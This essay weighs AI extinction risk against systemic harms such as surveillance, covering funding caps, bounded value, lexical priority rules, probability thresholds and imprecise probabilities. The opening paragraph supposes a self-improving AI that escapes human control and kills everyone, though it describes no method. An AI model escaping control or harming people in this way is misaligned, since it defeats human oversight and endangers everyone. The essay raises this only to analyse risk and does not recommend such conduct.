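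A skeptic about AI might argue that people will keep control of advanced systems, that early accidents would lead governments to act in time, and that killing every human would be extremely difficult even for a hostile AI. If each argument has a 20% chance of being wrong and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.8%. Even if extinction then had a 10% probability, the overall risk would be 0.08%, which is within the donor's limit. But the arguments may not be independent, because an AI that improved itself quickly could escape control, leave governments no time to react and find a way to kill everyone. If such a development had a 20% chance of happening and made all three arguments wrong, the same 10% probability of extinction would give an overall risk of 2%, about 16 times the limit.

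## Putting an upper bound on the priority of extinction risk

Skeptics who can't defend a probability of extinction, p, below the implied limit may still hold that extinction risk should get only limited priority. They might cap the money spent on it, or cap the badness they assign to extinction. Some of these caps raise the limit on p, and others don't change it.

### How much money AI safety already gets

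The argument for capping a budget is that returns diminish. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, who co-founded the largest funder of AI safety, now called Coefficient Giving, guessed that ten times as much money in a field like AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. If the guess holds at every level of spending, each tenfold increase makes the next dollar about a fifth as effective. Since p* = S/(rL), a tenfold increase would raise the donor's limit fivefold, from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

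A donor can therefore think extinction risk is the much larger problem and still give their next dollar to reducing systemic harms, because enough other people already fund AI safety.

The right cap on spending also depends on p, so a skeptic who says that current spending is enough is still making a claim about the probability of extinction. On Karnofsky's curve, someone who thinks extinction is ten times as likely should want about 27 times as much spending on extinction risk before switching to systemic harms.

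That spending has grown quickly. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $0.57 billion to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. These totals count some money twice and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If the curve is right, this growth raises the limit in the donor's example from 0.12% to about 0.28%.

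Philanthropy aimed at systemic harms is much smaller. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten foundations will spend that sum over five years on labor, democracy, education, the arts and security. That is $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of the AI safety figure. If both fields followed Karnofsky's curve, the next dollar would do more good on systemic harms even if AI safety work could achieve seven times as much at equal funding.

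But this comparison leaves out most of the work on systemic harms. Antitrust agencies, labor unions, courts and newspapers do some of it without calling it AI spending. Some AI safety money also funds this work. For example, the GTR AI Safety Fund, one of the 13 on Manifund's list, supports work on the concentration of power. Counting all this work, the ratio could be far below 18 to one, or even reversed.

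Outsiders can't easily judge whether AI safety has reached its cap. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in such a field, and that returns would diminish strongly far beyond that level. By that standard the field passed its cap years ago. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026, and says the foundation is still finding many projects it is excited about. The foundation is recruiting staff and founders, so it has reason to sound optimistic. Still, the field has far more organizations and researchers than in 2016, so Karnofsky's estimate may no longer apply.

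The foundation says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, estimates that each new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year. It says that with one fewer hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organizations that could use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups could usefully spend more, but not usefully enough to meet the foundation's standard at the current margin.

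If that is right, another dollar given to Coefficient Giving might do almost nothing this year, and even someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably give it elsewhere. But the work of someone with the skills to be a grantmaker would release millions of dollars. So the skeptic's case for capping the priority of extinction risk is stronger for money than for people's work.

Philanthropic funding may grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, projects about $6.84 billion a year, with a jump in 2028, mainly from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. On Karnofsky's curve, that would raise the limit by another factor of 2.5. But governments are still far below a cap by Jones's standard of at least 1% of GDP. All the philanthropy on Manifund's list comes to about 0.006% of American GDP.

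### Projects too large to judge separately

If governments spent on that scale, they could no longer judge each project on its own. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that preventing each of several catastrophes can pass a cost-benefit test even when preventing all of them would not.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve what people can consume at some future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, now and at that date. Preventing one is worth a sacrifice of up to 40%, so each is worth preventing on its own. Preventing both is worth 60%, less than twice as much, because people who have already given up a large share of their income feel the next sacrifice more. A society that had given up 40% to prevent the first catastrophe would pay at most a third of the remaining 60% to prevent the second, which costs 35%. Welfare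 in the model is −5 if society prevents neither catastrophe and −4.73 if it prevents both, but it is highest, at −4.62, if society prevents only one.

Preventing the worst catastrophe is not always the top priority. Suppose preventing catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing B or C costs a fifth each and is worth three eighths each. A society that could prevent only one should choose A, but one that could prevent any combination should prevent only B and C. A skeptic could treat extinction as A and two systemic harms as B and C.

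This works only when the projects take a large share of what society has, or when there are very many of them. Small projects still pass or fail on their own costs and benefits. Suppose society is already paying for a program against systemic harms that is worth a fraction w of all consumption. A small extra project must then have benefits that exceed its costs by a factor of

(1 − w)^(1 − η)

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If w is 20% and η is 2, the factor is 1.25. The limit for the $1 billion licensing rule would rise from 0.0012% to 0.0015%. With η at 4 it would nearly double. Even an enormous program against systemic harms therefore makes a modest difference to the probability a skeptic can accept.

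Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers: pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Considered alone, each was worth the cost of preventing. With η at 2, society should prevent all except climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. So the order of priority can change with η, on which economists disagree, even when everyone accepts the same probabilities.

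Extinction fits this model badly. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of some share of the population as at least as bad as losing five times that share of consumption. The death of a fifth of the population is then already as bad as losing all consumption, so the model cannot count extinction as any worse.

Extinction also differs from other catastrophes in how a second danger affects the value of preventing it. In the example with two catastrophes, the second raises the value of preventing the first from 33% of consumption to 40%, because it would leave people poorer. A second extinction risk lowers the value of preventing the first, because it might kill the people whom AI safety work had saved. If something else had a 20% chance of ending humanity this century regardless of that work, the donor's limit would rise from 0.12% to about 0.15%.

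### Dividing the money before comparing projects

Coefficient Giving practices worldview diversification, which caps the share of its money that goes to any one worldview. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about morality, facts and methods that favors a certain kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centered on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. The foundation generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, because it doubts there is a neutral scale for comparing the good they do.

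A funder can believe that extinction has a 10% chance this century and still set aside half the budget for systemic harms, without comparing that half with the other. The implied limit then applies to choices within each half, but not to the split between them.

However, dividing the money supports ranking systemic harms above extinction only if systemic harms get the larger share. Coefficient Giving will give over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, while GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for the health and poverty charities GiveWell recommends. None of the four worldviews centers on democracy or the distribution of power, so a skeptic would have to argue for a fifth that does.

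The dispute over AI is also probably not mainly about incomparable values. If two people agree that extinction would be terrible, but one puts its probability at 0.01% and the other at 1%, they disagree about a fact.

Karnofsky offered an argument that works even if a common scale exists. In his example, one of ten worldviews is five times as good a use of money as each of the others. An equal share of the budget achieves five units of good under the best worldview and one under each of the other nine. Putting the whole budget into the best one would only double the five units to 10, while splitting the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

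An equal split does better than giving everything to the best worldview as long as that worldview is less than nine times as good as the rest. In the donor's example, a 1% risk makes extinction research 8.2 times as good as the systemic program. If the other eight worldviews were as good as the systemic program, an equal split would be slightly better than giving everything to extinction research. The best split on the same curve gives extinction research about 69% of the money. If 10^14 future lives count, the research is 100,000 times as good. Karnofsky accepts that the argument probably fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

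Karnofsky also argues from fairness that people with different values, who didn't yet know which of them would be rich, might agree that whoever got the most money should spend some of it on the others' causes. If giving away nine tenths of a budget only halves what it achieves, the rich person loses little compared with what the others gain. Someone worried about surveillance could therefore fairly ask AI safety donors for money, whatever the risk of extinction. By the same argument, the foundations behind Humanity AI would owe some money to AI safety.

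Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed budget shares lead a funder to value the same things inconsistently. Suppose the last $1 million in the extinction budget prevents 80 expected deaths this year but only eight next year, while the last $1 million in the systemic budget frees 1,000 people from surveillance in either year. The funder could move $1 million from systemic harms to extinction this year and move it back next year. Over the two years, it would free just as many people and prevent 72 more expected deaths. A funder that refuses to compare the two budgets will miss this trade, which is better by the standards of both worldviews.

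### Working on what one does best

Many people who work on systemic harms don't need to cap the probability of extinction, because they aren't ranking one harm above the other. Suppose a labor lawyer's cases against automated hiring systems prevent harm equal to one death a year, and she would remove a billionth of the extinction risk if she worked in AI safety. She could put that risk as high as 12% and still be right to keep her job. For a machine-learning researcher who could do as much good on hiring systems but would remove a millionth of the risk in AI safety, the limit is 0.012%. If both think the risk is 1%, the lawyer should stay where she is and the researcher should work in AI safety.

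Mandates have the same effect. An agency with legal power over discrimination and none over AI development can't reduce extinction risk, so we can't infer from its work what its staff believe about that risk. Coefficient Giving likewise thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area, though it spreads its own money across several.

None of this determines how many lawyers and how many safety researchers a society should have. Legislatures can write new mandates, and universities can train people for work that few can do now. Lazar and colleagues were advising the public and its governments as a whole, so a division of labor cannot justify their advice.

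### Capping how bad extinction can be

A skeptic can also treat extinction as no worse than B deaths, which changes the limit on total importance from H/L to H/B. To accept a 1% risk of extinction over the century and keep the ranking, a skeptic must hold that extinction is at most 100 times as bad as the expected systemic harms.

In the earlier surveillance example, those harms were as bad as 100 million deaths, so B could be as high as 10 billion. That is more than the number of people alive, so a skeptic needs the cap only if future people count too. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the limit on the probability of extinction falls to one in a million. Capping the loss at 10 billion deaths raises the limit back to 1%, but requires the skeptic to ignore 99.99% of those lives.

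A skeptic who calls systemic harms ten times as important, or a donor who funds the systemic program, needs a much lower cap of one billion deaths if they still accept a 1% risk. Under that cap, a 50% chance of killing everyone counts as 500 million expected deaths. It would therefore seem better than the certain death of 600 million people, even though it kills 4.1 billion on average. Hardly anyone would accept this. A plausible cap can therefore keep the limit from falling toward zero when future generations are counted, but it can't raise the limit above the level set by people now alive.

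Even a high cap has odd consequences. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone about to die who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then a 0.998 probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21.

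Someone who keeps trading probability for vastly larger prizes, however unlikely the prizes become, is reckless. Stopping at any point means refusing a vastly larger prize because it is slightly less likely, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts an upper bound on value is therefore timid in this sense.

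They illustrate the problem with timidity using a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organizers can repeatedly improve the prize by accepting a small chance that the rescue partly fails.

| Version | Lives saved if all goes well (9.9%) | Lives saved if the rescue partly fails (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First change | 10,000 | 999 |
| Second change | 100,000 | 998 |
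| Thousandth change | 10^1003 | 0 |

Every change looks like an improvement, because it almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst loses one more. Yet a timid theory can rank the original above the last version, so it must reject at least one change. With a strict cap of 10 billion lives, it rejects the eighth. That change would save 100 billion people instead of 10 billion, but the cap gives the extra 90 billion no value, so the only difference that counts is the one additional death in the unlikely event that the rescue fails.

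Caps also make the value of what people do here depend on events elsewhere. If the total value of the universe has an upper limit, and wonderful civilizations flourished long ago in remote galaxies, there may be little value left to add. Ending poverty for hundreds of millions of people would then be trivial, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible. Human survival and preventing mass surveillance would become trivial for the same reason, so this kind of cap doesn't reliably favor ranking systemic harms above extinction. A skeptic could cap the difference an action makes instead of the total, but Beckstead and Thomas also point to objections to that.

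The skeptic's best reply is that unlimited value is no easier to accept. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any guaranteed benefit, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, any chance of an infinite reward is also better on such a theory than any guaranteed finite reward.

Maximizing expected value with no cap on value runs into trouble even without infinite prizes. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected value would trade whatever they had just won for another play. The capped theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine avoid both this problem and the one with infinite prizes.

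They see serious problems with both positions and don't choose between them, although they suspect that our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, which would favor the reckless position. They object more strongly to capping the badness of bad things, such as years of suffering, than to capping the value of good ones. This helps a skeptic who counts every death among people now alive and caps only the value of happy lives that would never begin.

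A skeptic who puts an upper bound on value must also apply one to the benefits of AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of Jones's 2024 model on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that would make everyone infinitely rich if it didn't kill them. If satisfaction from wealth has no upper bound, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking, but if it has one, only much smaller risks are worth taking. The assumption that keeps future generations from dominating the calculation therefore also weakens the case for building dangerous AI quickly.

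## Rules that always put some harms first

A skeptic who caps the badness of extinction still has to weigh it against systemic harms, and must put extinction first if it is probable enough. A lexical rule removes this comparison, because under it no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh any amount of a higher-ranked one. A skeptic whose rule ranks avoiding systemic harms higher could therefore grant that extinction has a 10% chance this century and still always put systemic harms first.

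The term "lexical priority" comes from the way dictionaries order words: "azure" precedes "baby" because its first letter comes earlier, and the later letters don't matter. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits the term to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed two principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote, freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second concerns opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls gave liberty priority, so a government may restrict a basic liberty only to protect basic liberties. It may not take the vote away from some citizens to make everyone richer, however large the gain.

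This ordering gives priority to only some of the harms on the skeptics' list. Mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the decline of the free press threaten basic liberties. Job losses, bad working conditions and income inequality fall under the second principle, so Rawls's rule would rank them below surveillance and give no reason to rank them above extinction.

### Putting rights first

A skeptic could say that surveillance and discrimination violate people's rights, and that no gain in welfare can make up for that. But extinction is more than a loss of welfare. It would end every person's life and, with it, every liberty they have. Ranking rights above welfare doesn't settle which of two threats to rights comes first. Rawls's exception would also seem to allow a licensing rule for AI developers, if the rule really lowered the risk of extinction. (Narayanan and Kapoor's objection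 that a state must justify its restrictions to all reasonable people is a separate one.)

The skeptic might answer that violating a right is worse than failing to prevent a violation. A police force that uses a discriminatory system violates rights itself, while a government that underfunds safety research only fails to prevent deaths. This distinction is a good reason to forbid the police to use the system, but it doesn't help decide where to send money, because a foundation that fights other people's surveillance is also only preventing violations.

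The remaining difference is that the surveillance is happening now, while extinction may never happen. So the skeptic has to explain why a chance that everyone's rights will be violated matters less than the certainty that some people's rights are being violated.

### Absolute rules under risk

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises this problem for absolute rules in general. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The rule in the example permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and nobody knows whether the skier means any harm. The question is how sure the rescuer must be that the skier is an attacker before it is permissible to shoot.

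*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways these rules could treat risk and finds a serious fault in each. Under one, any chance of violating a right is enough to forbid an act, so nearly every act is forbidden. Courts would have to close, since any conviction might be mistaken. A skeptic could not even fund audits of discriminatory software, because an audit might leak someone's personal records.

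If the rule requires certainty, it almost never applies. We can be practically certain that surveillance is happening, but not that a particular program will reduce it, so the rule wouldn't help a donor decide where to give.

A cutoff looks more sensible. Extinction would count as a violation of rights only if its probability were above, say, 1%. The trouble is that small risks add up. Suppose a government may approve any useful AI system with less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that each of six systems has an independent chance of 0.2%. The government may approve each of them. But the chance that at least one causes extinction is

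1 − 0.998^6 ≈ 1.2%

so the same cutoff forbids approving all six. A government that looked at systems one at a time could approve 100 of them without once breaking the rule, and would by then have accepted an 18% chance of extinction.

Huemer thinks this violates a basic principle. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when each act is right only if you don't do the other, as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off.

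One repair is to apply the cutoff to the total risk from a series of acts. Huemer objects that this would forbid criminal justice in any large society. Suppose the cutoff for punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000, a thousandth of the cutoff. Over a million convictions, they would still punish about ten innocent people, and the chance of punishing none would be about one in 22,000. If jurors had to count only the risks they had imposed themselves, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. With a 5% cutoff, a new jury could convict at 95% certainty, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99%.

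Another repair limits the risk to each individual. The rule can then permit courts, because different trials mostly endanger different defendants, but the repair fails for AI because every dangerous system endangers the same eight billion people. After six approvals, each of them faces a 1.2% risk. Huemer also shows that the repair has absurd results in war. With a 10% cutoff, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each resident of the ten cities had only a 10% chance of dying.

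Limiting the total risk works better for extinction than for trials. A large country will convict some innocent people whatever it does, but humanity can go extinct only once and may never do so. A government could set a maximum risk of 1% for the century and count each AI system's risk toward it. It could approve five of the six systems above, for a total of just under 1%, and would have to refuse the sixth. The rule is coherent, but it explicitly limits p. A skeptic who adopts it must still argue that the total risk from AI this century is below 1%.

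### Scoring harms separately

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical rules can guide risky choices, and Martin Smith has developed the proposal further. Each outcome gets two scores. In Smith's example, a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We compare options by their probability-weighted first scores and use the second scores only to break ties, so any number of headaches is better than one death.

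Using two scores works better than calling death infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. With two scores, the doctor would choose the safest drug. If death were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be infinitely bad too, and the doctor would have no reason to prefer the safest drug.

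The scores alone would still forbid a drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend if the drive had a one in 10 million chance of killing someone. So Lee-Stronach and Smith both add a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. With a threshold of one in five million, the drive is permissible.

A skeptic who uses this system must decide which score extinction belongs in. If violations of liberty go in the first score and deaths in the second, then one unlawful wiretap is worse than any number of deaths, which hardly any skeptic believes. If both go in the first score, the skeptic must compare them by expected value, and the implied limit on the probability of extinction returns. The system would then stop inequality from outweighing extinction or surveillance, but only the threshold can help the skeptic rank surveillance above extinction.

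Whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how we describe it. Smith imagines 10 million identical pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Handing a friend a random pill has a one in 10 million chance of killing them, which is below the threshold, so the rule permits it. But if we list each pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and we would have to ignore them all, including the cures.

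Smith's solution is to ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability. This may appeal to a skeptic who thinks AI is normal technology, but using it to dismiss extinction assumes that extinction would be an abnormal result of building machines more capable than people, which critics deny.

### Putting established harms first

A skeptic could instead rank harms by how well established they are, so that damage AI is already doing always comes before dangers that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state such a rule, but their idea of a speculative risk as one that research might show to be zero could support it.

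Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts asteroid YR4, whose path was already fixed, with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and more observations would do little to reduce it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss, because the argument for it depends on assumptions about how people build and use AI that research might show to be false.

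The first of the AI Futures Project's two objections is that the distinction is incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war are also matters of judgment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16%, and another quarter were at or above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Someone who knew the future would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of 0% or 100%. Everyone else lacks facts that could settle the matter, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The group admits that AI is harder to forecast, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

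I'd put it differently: the distinction is real, but AI risk falls on both sides of it.

Nobody can determine what a president will order in 2033 the way astronomers can determine an asteroid's path with a telescope. Researchers may be able to find out whether a training method gives AI systems dangerous goals, but they can't find out in advance whether a company in a hurry will release such a system anyway.

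The other objection is that ignoring speculative risks is a mistake even if the distinction holds. The AI Futures Project's comparison with early 2020 was meant to show this. One could reply that earlier pandemics made COVID-19 an ordinary, well-founded risk, but the group answers that people didn't treat it as one at the time. Many said there was "no evidence" that the virus would cause a pandemic, because forecasting one meant assuming that it would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. People could confirm that assumption by observation only after the virus had spread.

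The group also points out that many systemic harms fail the same test. Nobody is sure whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust, or has a precise model of either outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial job losses so far in only a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, so larger losses are still a forecast. A skeptic who put established harms first would have to rank present surveillance and discrimination above both extinction and the future decline of democracy.

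### What astronomers did about YR4

In its strictest form, this rule gives no weight to any probability of extinction short of certainty while established harms remain. The response to the asteroid YR4 shows how far that is from normal practice. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers how to deflect them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists the thresholds, agreed in 2017, at which these two international bodies act.

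| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | above 1% | over 10 meters | any |
| Start planning space missions | above 1% | over 50 meters | within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | above 10% | over 20 meters | within 20 years |

SMPAG calls the 1% level for warnings a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late.

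A telescope in Chile discovered YR4 on 27 December 2024, and the first calculations put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at about 0.05%. By 29 January 2025 the estimate had risen to 1.3%, and IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) warned of possible blast damage up to 50 kilometers from the impact. The network expected further observations to bring the probability back below 1%, but said it could also rise to a few tens of percent. In early February, IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the probability passed 10%.

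The probability of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. In a review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) counts more than 500 published observations by at least 63 observatories and other instruments. One of these was the James Webb Space Telescope, which helped show that the asteroid was about 60 meters across.

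Under the strict rule, the astronomers should have ignored YR4 and asked for the money to be spent on reducing a harm that was already happening. Few people would agree, even knowing that the asteroid will miss, and Narayanan and Kapoor would also disagree, because they favor measuring such risks early. But nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid, so the episode supports taking cheap measures when the probability is low and expensive ones only when it is higher.

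The 1% threshold for warning governments about an asteroid doesn't support ignoring a risk of extinction below 1%. Astronomers were already tracking the asteroid YR4 when its chance of impact was 0.05%. An asteroid of that size also couldn't have killed everyone. Even if it had been certain to hit a city and kill five million people, a 1% chance of impact would have meant 50,000 expected deaths, about as many as a 0.0006% chance of human extinction.

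### Ignoring small probabilities

A skeptic can also use a de minimis threshold without any ranking of goods. Call the threshold t. The skeptic ignores extinction if its probability is below t and otherwise compares expected values in the usual way. The ranking then survives if p is below either t or the implied limit p*, so the effective limit is the larger of the two:

p ≤ max(t, p*)

A threshold t of 1% raises the donor's limit from 0.12% to 1%, while a t of 0.01% leaves it at 0.12%. Mathers had to infer a limit from what skeptics prioritize, but a skeptic with a threshold states the limit openly and must then argue that the risk is below it.

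Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed very low thresholds. Thorstad lists three in *Epistemics (Part 10)*: about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Borel, and 5 × 10^-16, or one in two quadrillion, from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The table applies each threshold to limits from the earlier examples.

| Example | No threshold | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
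|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, counting people alive today | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| $1 billion licensing rule | 0.0012% | 0.0012% | 0.0012% | 0.0012% |
| Donor, counting 10^14 future lives | one in ten million | one in 100,000 | one in a million | one in ten million |

A skeptic who accepts an extinction risk between 0.1% and 1% can't use any of these thresholds to dismiss it. Even 0.1% is 100 times Condorcet's threshold, 1,000 times Borel's and two trillion times Monton's. Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds do matter when future generations count. Thorstad's own estimate of one in five million by 2070 was too high for a donor who counts 10^14 future lives to rank systemic harms first, but it is below Borel's threshold, so under Borel's rule the donor could ignore it.

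Everyday behavior also suggests a low threshold. In a passage Thorstad quotes, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Martin Smith and Lee-Stronach both accept that the threshold may depend on how much is at stake. If so, it should be lower when everyone could die than when one person could die on the way to the pharmacy. Yet a skeptic who ignores a 0.1% chance of extinction uses a threshold 5,000 times as high as the one in five million that made the drive permissible.

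Skeptics do better if they apply the threshold to the chance that their money prevents extinction. That chance is rp, where p is the risk of extinction and r is the fraction of that risk the money removes. In the donor's example r is 0.1%, so a donor who ignores chances below one in 100,000 can accept an extinction risk of up to 1% and still fund the systemic program. Borel's threshold would allow a risk of only 0.1%, which is below the donor's existing limit. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which is just enough to reach Condorcet's threshold.

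But when the threshold is used this way, whether a donor may ignore the risk of extinction depends on the size of the donation. Suppose the risk is 1% and a thousand people give $1 million each instead of one person giving $1 billion. Each gift has about a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, so every donor may ignore it, although together they have a one in 100,000 chance. The threshold would also count against work on systemic harms, since a small gift to a campaign for a privacy law is very unlikely to decide whether the law passes.

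Dividing a risk into short periods causes the same problem. A 1% risk over a century is about one in 3.7 million per day. Someone who ignored every daily risk below one in a million would ignore this one every day for a hundred years. The threshold must therefore apply to the whole period in which people could act, and a small yearly risk can add up to more than the threshold over a century.

### Opponents with lexical rules of their own

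Some people who reject the skeptics' ranking also use a lexical rule. They argue that extinction is categorically more important than other harms because society can recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a mathematical version of a similar idea for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

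Such a rule has the same faults when it puts extinction first. If any chance counts, nobody may spend a dollar on fighting surveillance or malaria while another dollar could lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Governments might not even be able to use the rule to decide whether to stop AI development, because stopping could also remove a small chance that AI would save humanity from a pandemic. Ignoring chances below a cutoff would avoid this, but the small risks ignored would again add up.

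Mathers's objection doesn't depend on a rule like this. Mathers counts extinction as about eight billion deaths, which a large enough systemic harm can outweigh. If the risk of extinction over the century is 0.01%, the expected toll is 820,000 deaths. The surveillance in the earlier example, which is as bad as 100 million deaths, would then be more than 100 times as important as the extinction risk.

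## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

Applying the implied limit requires comparing it with a single probability of extinction. A skeptic could reply that the evidence supports only a range, say 0.01% to 5% over the century, and that no number in that range is better supported than the others.

### When evidence is too thin for one number

Philosophers represent such a belief with a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Seamus Bradley compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree. For example, one member might put the risk of extinction by AI this century at 0.01%, another at 5%, and the others somewhere in between.

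The philosopher James Joyce argues for credal sets with an example of two coins. You know that one coin is fair, and have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the other, which may be heavily biased either way. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails from either coin, so if you had to use a single probability, it would be 50% for both. Joyce thinks this hides the fact that plenty of evidence supports 50% for the fair coin and none supports it for the other. With a credal set, you would give heads a probability of 50% for the fair coin and a range from zero to 100% for the unknown one.

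Defenders of single probabilities answer that the difference appears when you see another toss, which should change your mind a lot about the unknown coin but hardly at all about the fair one. Bradley replies that this doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin today, which seems a reasonable preference.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example closer to the AI case. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics about such bags, so it is hard to see why the probability that toothpaste comes next should be 54% rather than 18%. A cleverer observer with the same evidence would have the same difficulty.

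Forecasts of extinction by AI seem to have a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate in the 2022 tournament was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

### When to average the range

Someone can give a range and still have a single probability rather than a credal set. If they think the risk is either 0.01% or 5%, and can say how likely each figure is to be correct, their probability is the weighted average of the two. If the figures are equally likely, that average is about 2.5%, and the research in the donor's example would prevent about 205,000 expected deaths. The donor would fund the systemic program instead only if they gave the 5% figure no more than a 2.2% chance of being correct.

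Expected value depends on this average, even when the median is far lower. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, reports a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that someone builds a sufficiently advanced AI, they estimated the probability of each step on a path to catastrophe from an AI out of human control, with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%, or 29.6% for the self-described experts. Yet the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

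When several uncertain probabilities are multiplied, the same beliefs can produce a high average and a low typical value. Suppose a catastrophe requires four independent things to go wrong, and we think each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of doing so. That makes 16 equally likely combinations. The risk is below 1% in 11 of them, and the median is 0.81%. But if all four chances are 90%, the risk is 66%, and combinations like this pull the average up to 6.25%.

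A donor who doesn't know which combination is correct should use 6.25%, since the median would understate the expected deaths almost eightfold. The contest essay predicts that most efforts to reduce the risk that were cost-effective before will remain so, and recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That research is worth doing because it could show that donations are badly needed or that they would do more good elsewhere.

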